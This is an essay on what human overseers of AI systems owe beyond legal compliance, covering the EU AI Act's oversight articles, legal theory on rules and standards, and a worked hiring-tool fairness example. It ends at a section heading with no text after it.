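# Human oversight of AI when the rules are silent: what responsible overseers owe beyond legal compliance

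## What the law asks of human overseers and what it leaves open

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means monitoring an AI system in use and stepping in to reduce the risks it creates. For example, a bank employee might review a credit-scoring system's refusals, or an operator might watch over a fleet of driverless cars from a control room. The overseer is the person an organisation assigns to this task. Some overseers only watch the system, while others also use it for their own decisions, like a recruiter who reads its recommendations before inviting candidates.

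Several countries legally require human oversight of AI. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, name Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, and describe their rules as less specific than those of the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires oversight of high-risk AI systems, including tools for hiring and credit scoring. It does not specify how much oversight is enough or which values an overseer should apply, and some cases fall under no rule. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers disagree about what a responsible overseer owes in those cases.

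The Act does not define human oversight. The term is not among the 68 original definitions reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, or the two about company size that a 2026 amendment added. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, gives a usable definition. It describes oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system runs, with the aim of "sufficiently mitigating risks". The paper reports on a summer 2025 seminar of lawyers, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg told the seminar that the Act's concept is narrower than the ordinary one. People also speak of oversight when someone re-examines a decision after a complaint or inspects a system after the event, but the Act's duties cover only oversight during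 use, by a person who is able to intervene.

The law places duties on two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses the system. A software company that sells a CV-screening tool is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. An employer can become a provider without meaning to. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), this happens when it puts its own brand on another firm's high-risk system. Having a person check the results does not take a system out of the high-risk category. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, took the position that human involvement "has no effect on the classification".

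### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 concerns system design, so its duties fall on the provider. Paragraph 1, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The Act doesn't define "effectively". An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button, that the overseer has attended a training course, and that somebody has warned them about over-trusting the output. Or the auditor could have overseers monitor the system for a set period and count how many bad outputs they catch. A company might pass the first test and fail the second with the same staff and software. Langer and colleagues, who describe both approaches, find the checklist cheap but potentially ineffective, and the trial expensive and hard to transfer from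 one workplace to another. They warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant".

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and accuracy. The paragraph does not state how far risks must be reduced. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This works well enough for physical injuries such as crushed fingers, but there is no unit for the severity of losing an interview because of one's sex. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act joins two approaches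 that do not match. Product safety law treats harm as measurable and compares it with a baseline of acceptable risk, while the protection of fundamental rights depends on weighing what is proportionate.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be "commensurate" with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. The provider builds the measures into the system where technically feasible, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. More risk calls for more oversight, but the article does not specify how much more or in what form, such as a second overseer or a warning light. Providers must also decide this before the system goes on the market, when they may know little about the overseers' workload.

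Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it, so that they can detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output in place of one's own checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
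- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

"Appropriate and proportionate" qualifies the whole list, and the Act does not define that phrase either. A provider can therefore argue that a simple tool needs less of everything on the list.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law names any. The Act does not mention the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is distrust of a system that is more accurate than the person judging it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this omission may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as they do not shift decisions to the machine. They also see a risk that providers will treat "remain aware" as requiring only a notice in the manual. In their view, effective oversight, which the Act requires, must include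 measures that make automation bias less likely.

Overseers must be able to override an output "in any particular situation", but the article sets no duty to reject a bad output and no test of what makes one bad. It is also unclear what the stop button should achieve outside a factory. A working group at Dagstuhl that studied job-matching platforms listed the meaning of "safe state" among its open problems, since such systems do not run in real time. Stopping a saw protects the person next to it, but stopping a recruitment tool halfway leaves applications unread and may not protect the applicants.

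Only paragraph 5 of the article sets a minimum number of overseers. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

### The deployer's duties under Article 26

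Article 26 sets out the duties of the organisation that uses the system. Its central provision is paragraph 2, which, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". "Necessary" sets the standard here, as "effectively" does in Article 14, and the Act defines it no better. Legislators kept this stricter wording for overseers when they loosened a neighbouring duty. Since July 2026, a company need only take measures to support its staff's general knowledge of AI, and it does not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

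Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use. Under paragraph 3, they remain free to organise their own resources, and all their other legal obligations still apply. They must ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, cooperate with the authorities, and tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace. Public authorities must check that the system is in the EU's database and may not use it if it is missing.

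Paragraph 5 comes closest to specifying when to intervene. Deployers must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If they have "reason to consider" that even correct use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. They must report serious incidents immediately. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers not only deaths and severe damage to infrastructure but also any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool would count.

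All these duties bind the deployer. An overseer who is an employee has no duties of their own under either article. The provider must enable the overseer's abilities and the employer must grant their authority, but any obligation to use them has to come from an employment contract, professional ethics, or the overseer's own conscience.

### When the rules apply, and what applies already

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The original date was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. The legislators said they postponed it because technical standards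 were late and national authorities were slow to be set up.

A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption applies to the type and model, so it also covers copies sold later. A private employer who buys a screening tool in 2029 would therefore have no duties under Article 26 for that tool if it was first sold in 2026 and its design has not changed.

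Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies until then and will continue to apply alongside the Act. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects for them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. It is unclear how much a human must contribute before a decision stops being "solely" automated, but the EU Court of Justice's ruling in SCHUFA, a case about credit scores, made a merely formal human role a weak defence. Laux and Ruschemeier read the court as asking whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even where a person had full power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a company could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. A likely example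 is a recruiter who never opens the applications that a tool has rejected.

### Three ways a rule can be silent

A written rule can leave an overseer without an answer if it does not cover the case, uses a term it does not define, or conflicts with another rule when neither has priority.

In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, Lauber-Rönsberg gives the smart toy as an example of a case the Act does not cover. The Act assigns oversight through the deployer, a term that excludes anyone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity. A family that buys a talking toy is therefore not a deployer, and Article 26 obliges nobody to monitor what the toy says to the child. The Act also leaves gaps in the oversight of systems it does cover. A new Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council inserted in July 2026, permits deployers to process sensitive data such as ethnic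 origin to detect bias, under strict conditions, but expressly creates no obligation to look for bias. An employer who suspects that a tool rejects applicants from one ethnic group may investigate, but the article does not require it.

"Effectively" is the clearest example of an undefined term, and more careful drafting would only move the problem. A legal working group at Dagstuhl concluded that legal criteria alone cannot determine whether oversight is effective, and that any threshold of "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement about what ought to be done or what is good enough. This is the considered opinion of four legal scholars in a short summary, with no experiment behind it. But suppose a trial shows that overseers catch 70 of every 100 wrongful rejections. Whether 70 is enough depends on how bad a wrongful rejection is, what catching 80 would require, and who should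 bear that burden, and no further trial will answer those questions. The people drafting a technical standard could set the threshold at 70, but they would then be making the judgement themselves. Official guidance may narrow the range. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on both articles, and Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14.

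Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from earlier work on hiring to show how a provider's instructions can conflict with discrimination law. A provider declares its tool fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test, although selecting one more woman would have closed the gap. The employer may reasonably think the result fair. Article 26 requires the employer to follow the provider's instructions and also keeps its duties under discrimination law in force, but gives no method for resolving a conflict between them. Laux and Ruschemeier interpret the Act to mean that the overseer should look to discrimination law and need not adhere to the provider's statistics. Their interpretation is plausible, but EU discrimination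 law has so far relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics, so an overseer who sets aside the provider's figure has no other figure to use.

### Four senses of "responsible"

People who disagree about what overseers owe often confuse different meanings of responsibility. A forward-looking duty is something a person ought to do from now on, such as reading a sample of the rejected applications every week. A person is blameworthy for a past wrong if they could have known it was wrong and could have avoided it. Answerability is the duty to give reasons to those affected. Someone who is not at fault can still have this duty, such as a personnel manager who has to explain to an applicant how a software error kept them from getting an interview.

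Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or accept punishment. The EU has no liability statute specifically for AI. Bauer (2026) reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the Commission withdrew its proposal for one in February 2025, which leaves a revised directive on defective products that member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026.

### A hiring tool with two fairness scores

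Suppose an employer in 2028 uses a screening tool, new to the market that year, to decide whom to interview. Six hundred men and 400 women apply. A recruiter oversees the tool. To check it, the provider labels each applicant as qualified or unqualified by its own criteria. The provider considers the tool fair if it identifies the same share of qualified men as of qualified women.

| | Men | Women |
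|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Shortlisted | 180 (30%) | 80 (20%) |
| Qualified, by the provider's labels | 200 | 80 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 150 (75% of the qualified) | 60 (75% of the qualified) |
| Unqualified but shortlisted | 30 | 20 |

The tool meets the provider's measure exactly, yet a man who applies has a 30% chance of an interview and a woman 20%, a ratio of 0.67. With this many applicants, chance alone would produce so wide a gap less than once in a thousand rounds. An overseer who reviewed applications one by one would never see the gap. Largely for this reason, the Dagstuhl group on job matching separated risks to individuals from aggregate risks such as long-term discrimination, and wanted overseers to have information about both.

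The two scores diverge because a third of the men are labelled qualified, but only a fifth of the women. A tool that made no mistakes by those labels would shortlist 200 men and 80 women, and the ratio would drop to 0.6. Langer and colleagues make the general point that the several definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once.

American regulators would treat a ratio of 0.67 as a sign of adverse impact, because it falls below the 80% threshold in their four-fifths rule of thumb, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's. That would open an inquiry, but it wouldn't settle whether the employer broke the law. EU discrimination law sets no general numerical cut-off. Courts ask whether an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, and whether the employer can justify it. The ratio is relevant to whether there is a disadvantage, but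 not to whether the employer can justify it.

The overseer could try to repair the list by adding 16 women, which would bring the ratio up to 0.8. But if all 16 came from the 20 qualified women whom the tool missed, the final list would contain 95% of the qualified women and 75% of the qualified men, and it would fail the provider's measure. Removing the 30 unqualified men would satisfy both measures exactly, but it would keep the 20 unqualified women, and choosing whom to remove by sex may itself be unlawful. A looser threshold for everyone is cleaner. If the tool found 90% of the qualified people in each group and let through 22.5% of the unqualified, it would satisfy both measures, but the employer would have 414 people to interview instead of the planned 260.

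This analysis assumes the labels are correct. Perhaps the provider's criteria reward unbroken employment, and 40 of the women labelled unqualified have had career breaks but could do the job well. The table would be the same, but 120 women would be qualified and the tool would have found between 60 and 80 of them, a success rate of 50% to 67%.

If the shortlist is unlawfully discriminatory, the employer has a serious incident to report; otherwise, the tool has done what its provider promised. The overseer has to act before any court has decided which is true. They may override any of the thousand outputs, or stop the tool and have people read the applications, and they must decide whether to do either.

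## The view that clear rules should decide and overseers should apply them

On one view, public rules rather than the recruiter should settle how large a gap between men and women an employer may accept, and an overseer's job is to apply those rules accurately. If the rules don't cover a case, the overseer takes the question to someone with the authority to answer it.

Suppose the tool gives the same shortlist to two of the employer's offices. In one, the recruiter believes fairness requires similar selection rates and adds 16 women. In the other, the recruiter believes fairness means taking applicants strictly in order of score and changes nothing. Both recruiters are conscientious, but a woman just below the cut-off gets an interview from one office and a rejection from the other only because different people were on duty. Under a published rule, both offices would treat her the same way.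 She could read the rule before applying, and she could ask a court whether it was lawful and whether the employer had followed it. She cannot do this with a recruiter's private convictions, which she will probably never hear about.

Voters choose legislators and can remove them, and legislators have to defend a rule in public before they adopt it. But a personnel department chose the recruiter, presumably for being good at recruiting. Published rules can be unjust, but people can see an unjust rule and campaign against it.

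### Ethics as a way around the law

Some critics also distrust private ethics for political reasons. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that companies and governments were turning to ethics as the "easy" alternative to binding law. Wagner describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data with no legal basis.

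Wagner also criticized the European Commission, which in 2018 planned to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why the Commission did not simply call for implementing those rights. A person can go to court over a right, but has no legal recourse when a company ignores an ethical guideline. The Commission threatened stricter regulation but did not specify what would trigger it. Wagner inferred that companies would probably have to violate the guidelines often, and publicly, before anyone could enforce them.

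The DeepMind story comes from a single remark on a panel, and the complaint about guidelines is dated now that the EU has passed the AI Act. The general worry still applies to human oversight. If an applicant complained about a shortlist, the employer could respond by describing its recruiter's ethics training, and the applicant would have nothing to enforce.

Wagner accepts a role for ethics, and lists minimum criteria for taking an ethical approach seriously. Anyone proposing one should involve outsiders early, submit to independent oversight, explain their decisions openly and justify a stable list of standards. They should not let ethics replace fundamental rights, and they should state what happens when their commitments conflict with the law. A recruiter who privately decides what fairness requires meets almost none of these criteria, but a written company policy could meet them all.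 The criteria therefore count against private ethics more than against ethics as such. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) warns of the opposite mistake, dismissing moral reasoning because companies have misused the word "ethics". Wagner too later looked for ways to combine ethics with regulation, in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* (Delacroix and Wagner, 2021).

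### Hart on why rules run out

Anyone who wants rules to decide needs to explain what happens when the rules don't settle a case. The best-known explanation comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but bicycles, roller skates and a child's electric toy car resemble a car in only some ways, and the word "vehicle" does not settle whether they are banned. Hart called this uncertainty in how general words apply "open texture".

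A rule for overseers would also have doubtful cases. One such rule might require a person to review every rejection, of which there are 740 in the hiring example. Reading an application for five minutes clearly counts as review and never opening it clearly doesn't, but looking at it for twenty seconds with the tool's score on the screen might or might not count. Defining "review" would help somewhat, but the definition would use other general words, which would have doubtful cases of their own.

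Hart gave two reasons why careful drafting cannot remove the problem. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in cases they did not foresee. Whoever banned vehicles from the park decided that quiet mattered more than cars, but had not considered whether it mattered more than children's pleasure in toy cars. The EU's legislators chose to protect job applicants' fundamental rights, but nothing in Article 14 shows that they chose between equal selection rates and equal accuracy for a tool that cannot deliver both. They could have set a number anyway, but Hart objected to fixing answers in advance because it settles such questions "in the dark", before anyone knows what is at stake.

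Someone must then decide whether the new case is close enough to the plain ones in the respects that matter. Hart regarded this as a real choice, which can be reasonable even though the rule does not determine it. He gave the choice to courts and other officials. Where a rule's application is uncertain, private individuals "can only predict how courts will decide" and adjust their behaviour. A recruiter is not an official, so on Hart's view a recruiter facing a silent rule can only make such a prediction and has no power to make law.

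Hart also described two ways legislators can handle subjects too varied for exact rules. They can set a general standard, have a specialised body spell it out for each industry, and hold back penalties until it has done so. The EU did something close to this when it postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards were late. Legislators can also require reasonable care and leave people to judge what that involves, subject to correction by a court. People may then learn what the law required only after they have broken it. The AI Act will probably involve some of both. Laux and Ruschemeier expect technical standards to leave some difficult normative questions unanswered and the Act to keep relying on local human judgement.

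Hart's example of a scorer in a game suggests that an overseer can have the power to override any output and still be bound by rules. The players cannot overturn the scorer's ruling, but the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule and can get the score wrong. If the score were whatever the scorer chose, they would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". A defender of clear rules would give overseers only the power a scorer has in the ordinary game.

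The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that even Hart's plain cases were less plain than they looked. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) discusses Fuller's example of a working military truck that people want to mount in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell what a rule covers without consulting its purpose. Suppose an employer instructs its overseer to stop the tool whenever it produces an incorrect output, and the tool misprints an applicant's phone number. The instruction clearly applies, but stopping the tool would be silly. The best reply is that whoever issued the rule should make the exception, because an overseer who disregards clear words once may do so again when the words are right. That reply is sound if a manager can be reached within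 the hour, but otherwise the tool stays stopped over a minor error.

### Dworkin on principles that still bind

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, objected that Hart left judges too free. In *The Model of Rules* (1967), he discussed Riggs v. Palmer (1889), a New York case about a young man who had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statute on wills, read literally, gave him the property, but the court refused it to him on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin argued that this principle was already law, although the statute did not contain it, and that the judges had a duty to take it into account. He distinguished rules, which either apply or do not, from principles, which judges must weigh against one another.

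Dworkin distinguished different meanings of "discretion". If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has to use judgement but can choose wrongly. If the order is to take any five men, the sergeant is free to choose. Dworkin thought that a judge in a hard case has only the first kind of discretion, and so can still decide wrongly.

For an overseer, this means that the law still offers guidance where the AI Act is silent. The recruiter should look for principles already in the legal system, such as equal treatment of men and women, and give them the weight courts would, without relying on a personal view of a just society. This keeps the connection to public authority but gives up much of the certainty that made rules attractive. *Dworkin on Hart*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, objects that people trying to comply can be "just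 as much in the dark" when judges apply principles as when they make new law. In the hiring example, equal treatment is a reason to investigate the low selection rate for women, but also a reason not to add women to the list because of their sex.

However, disagreement among lawyers does not prove that no rule exists. Timothy Endicott's *Are there any rules?* (2001) argues, against Dworkin, that law can be a system of rules even where people disagree widely and deeply about what it requires. A recruiter who gets conflicting opinions from two lawyers has learned that the answer is uncertain, but is not therefore free to choose a third.

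### Kaplow on when a precise rule is worth its cost

The legal economist Louis Kaplow asked when clearer rules are worth the money they cost. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from open legal standards (not the technical standards that engineers write) by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit, while a court or authority decides the content of a standard afterwards, as when a judge decides whether someone drove with reasonable care. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats precision as a separate matter, since lawmakers can write a crude rule or a very detailed one.

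Kaplow argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. How often the law will be used therefore matters a great deal. If a rule costs F more to write than a standard, and saves c each time someone has to work out what the law requires, it is cheaper once people have used it more than F/c times. As an invented example, suppose it cost an extra €2 million to establish what share of wrongful rejections a hiring overseer must catch, and each employer then saved €4,000 in legal advice. The rule would pay for itself after 500 employers had used it.

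Many more than 500 employers in the EU will use hiring tools, which supports the demand for clearer rules. But one number for every tool and every job would be too strict for some and too lax for others, and the sum above leaves out the harm from both errors. A precise rule may also measure the wrong thing. Bauer points out that outsiders can observe whether an employer assigned and trained an overseer, but cannot readily verify whether that person can override the system when it matters. Legislators who want an enforceable rule therefore have a reason to require training rather than the ability to override.

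Kaplow's analysis suggests that legislators may deliberately leave a statute silent to save the expense of working out an answer. Employers then have to work it out themselves, and a recruiter who guesses has skipped that work. When a thousand applicants are affected, a lawyer's opinion costs little per applicant.

### Following the rules as a defence

Courts generally don't accept compliance with rules as proof of due care, which counts against the view that good oversight means following the rules. In American negligence law, obeying a statute or following an industry's custom is evidence of care, but a court can still find that a reasonable person would have done more.

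The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided in 1932 by the Second Circuit, the US federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928 two tugs, the Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. Around midnight, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale followed, and each tug lost a barge off New Jersey. A station at Arlington had broadcast forecasts twice a day, and that evening's forecast warned of winds "becoming fresh to strong". Neither tug received it because the only radios on board, the masters' private sets, were out of order. Four other tows had sheltered at the breakwater, and two of their masters testified that they had received the milder morning forecast or its equivalent. The master of the Montrose admitted that he would have put in too if he had received a report like the evening one.

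The tugs' owner had broken no rule about receivers. The federal statute on ships' radios concerned transmitters, for calling for help. Carrying receivers was not customary either, since only one towing line supplied them to its tugs. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs liable, because an adequate set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it warned of dangers that the tugs "can learn of in no other way". Hand wrote that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new devices, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required".

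The decision is a limited precedent. It turned on whether the tugs were seaworthy, and Hand did not need the broader claim that a universal practice can be careless, because some tugs did carry receivers. Later courts have still applied that claim to negligence. In Helling v. Carey (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test patients that young. That case is unusual because American courts tend to defer to medical custom. But in 2023 a federal court in Wisconsin cited Hand's opinion together with the principle that even formal industry standards do not settle whether someone was negligent.

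The same argument could be made about a hiring tool. Suppose that by 2028 some employers have a cheap chart of selection rates by sex, but this employer does not, and no rule requires one. The employer's recruiter reads applications one at a time and so cannot see the gap between men's and women's rates, much as the tugs' crews could not see the weather ahead. European courts would apply their own law, but the employer would be unwise to rely on the absence of a rule.

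Compliance is also not a full defence under European product law. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Its preamble (*Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024) counts AI providers as manufacturers. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A product can therefore meet every legal requirement and still be defective. Safety rules are one of nine listed circumstances that a court must consider.

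Breaking a rule hurts a manufacturer more than following it helps. If a claimant shows that a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question, the court presumes a defect, and the manufacturer has to rebut the presumption. No article creates a presumption that a compliant product is safe. Compliance is a complete defence only if it was "precisely the reason" for the defect, as the preamble puts it. If a regulation required a patient monitor to stay silent below a certain reading, and a patient died because it did, the manufacturer could use this defence. The defence would not cover a manufacturer that met every requirement but left out a cheap additional alarm.

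The directive also limits how far a provider can shift the blame to an overseer. Warnings do not make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use can include a user's lapse of concentration. A court cannot reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim because someone else's failure contributed to the damage. If defective diagnostic software injures a patient, its provider owes the patient full compensation even if an inattentive doctor missed the error. National law may let the provider recover part of that compensation from others.

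None of this would help the women whom the hiring tool rejected. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. Its preamble excludes liability for discrimination alone. The women would have to rely on discrimination law, and their claim would normally be against the employer.

### Courts decide, but overseers act first

A defender of clear rules can reasonably reply that judges made the findings in these examples, after hearing both sides, and gave reasons that a higher court could review. Hand said that courts must say what is required, and he did not extend that power to tug masters. The Second Circuit did leave the masters some discretion, treating their decision not to turn back in the storm as final unless it was plainly wrong, but it based the tugs' liability on missing equipment. If a case exposes a gap, legislators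 can close it with a better rule, so that everyone knows what to do in later cases.

This answers the question of who has the last word, but it is less convincing about how to act before a court has ruled. The court judged the tugs by what prudent masters would have done, so someone had to be prudent before there was a ruling to follow. An owner who waited for a rule about radio receivers would have lost the barges and then lost in court. Better rules will help the next recruiter, but if Hart is right, cases will keep appearing that the rules' authors did not foresee.

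I think the view survives in a weaker form.

The law includes the open standard of due care, so applying the law means applying that standard too. A recruiter can do this without relying on personal ethics, by asking what a careful employer would do, what precautions cost, what other firms have found necessary, and how a court would probably see it. Two careful recruiters may still reach different answers, so some of the consistency expected from clear rules is lost. But a recruiter who personally wants men and women to have equal interview rates would have no authority to impose them.

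### What the recruiter should do

On this view, the recruiter starts with the written rules, which do not settle whether to accept the shortlist. No rule requires the recruiter to reject it, but meeting the provider's measure is not enough to approve it. The recruiter may not add 16 women on their own initiative.

The rule that comes closest to applying is Article 26, which requires the employer to suspend the tool and report it if there is "reason to consider" that it may present a risk. A strict reader would say that an unexplained ratio of 0.67 is reason enough, since the wording requires only a possible risk. Others would object that most selection tools produce some gap, so this reading would shut many of them down. The recruiter has no authority to settle this. He or she should send the figures to the employer's lawyers the same day, along with any suspicion that the provider's criteria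 penalise career breaks, and ask that nobody send rejections until the lawyers reply.

If the lawyers expect a court to find an unjustified disadvantage, the employer should suspend and report the tool, and have people read the applications. If they think the criteria are defensible, the recruiter should invite the 180 men and 80 women, despite believing the tool has passed over women who could do the job. The recruiter can put that objection in writing and ask the Commission for a clearer rule, though it would come too late for these applicants.

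## The view that an overseer must be a morally responsible person who wants to reduce risk

A recruiter could send the figures to the lawyers, wait for their answer and file an objection without caring what happens to the applicants. Some researchers would call that indifference a defect in the oversight itself. Lawyers can only respond to what an overseer notices and passes on, and an overseer who doesn't care will probably notice less.

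Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, a team from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, developed this view in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They take the main objective of oversight to be reducing risk, as Article 14 of the AI Act does. To reduce a risk reliably, they argue, a person must have an available action that can avert it, know about both the risk and the action, be capable of carrying the action out, and want to do so. They accept that someone who chose a different objective, such as accuracy or public trust, might define effective oversight differently.

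### Four conditions, and how oversight fails without each

Causal power is the ability to make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects. How much power an overseer needs depends on the setting. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, but someone overseeing a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. An overseer whose stop button is broken has what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", whereas a working button is a real option even if using it would halt a whole production line.

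The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, adopted the four conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and collected examples of failed oversight. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but its members had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, however expert, alert and well-meaning they were.

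Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which interventions would help. Courts in the Basque Country use a risk score called EPV-R to help assess how likely someone is to commit severe violence against a partner. Judges make the decision themselves, so they have causal power. But the EDPS cites reports that judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret the score, and that some followed it uncritically.

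Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through. A person can lose it through exhaustion, a seizure, or a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it. Sterz and colleagues count even an operator who quickly slams a stop button by reflex as self-controlled. The EDPS's example of an overseer unable to do the task is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on a phone. But the driver also didn't know what was on the road, and watching a show at work looks at least partly like a failure of intention. A driver who sees the pedestrian, has a working brake, and desperately wants to stop but freezes would be a clearer example of lost self-control.

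Fitting intentions are those that suit the overseer's role. The overseer must aim to reduce risk while giving suitable weight to other things that matter, such as the interests of the system's users. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer of university admissions who has power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm by overriding the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

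Oversight can also fail without malice. Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme matched tax data against welfare claims and sent people debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff could in theory have overridden the system, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. The condition that overseers want to reduce risk doesn't require noble motives. A recruiter who looks for wrongful rejections only to keep the job still meets it, because they intend to find them.

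### The step to moral responsibility

Sterz and colleagues connect the four conditions to moral responsibility as follows:

1. An overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.
2. A person is morally responsible for something if and only if they have causal power over it, sufficient knowledge of their situation, and self-control.
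3. Therefore, an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible for reducing the risk and have fitting intentions.

They summarize the view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". The conclusion follows by substitution, so rejecting it requires rejecting one of the two definitions. The definition of responsibility is fairly conventional. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, also lists control, causation and knowledge as the usual requirements. Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame or praise, since a person must be responsible for an outcome to deserve either.

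If the slogan is right, an employer cannot give an overseer a pseudo-option and then hold that person morally responsible for the harm. People's sense of responsibility may follow a similar pattern. In the drone experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The account also allows several people to be responsible for the same risk. If the employer and the recruiter could both have prevented a wrongful rejection, neither can escape responsibility by blaming the other.

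The second definition gives an implausible result when an overseer chooses not to know. Suppose the recruiter could open a chart of selection rates by sex, but leaves it closed because a bad result would mean more work. The recruiter then lacks knowledge and so, by the definition, isn't responsible for the rejections. Beckers's informal version of the knowledge requirement works better, because it is met if the person should have been able to foresee the outcome. Sterz and colleagues don't discuss such a case, but they could reply that the recruiter is responsible for leaving the chart closed, because the recruiter knew it existed and was free to open it.

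### Which conditions the AI Act covers

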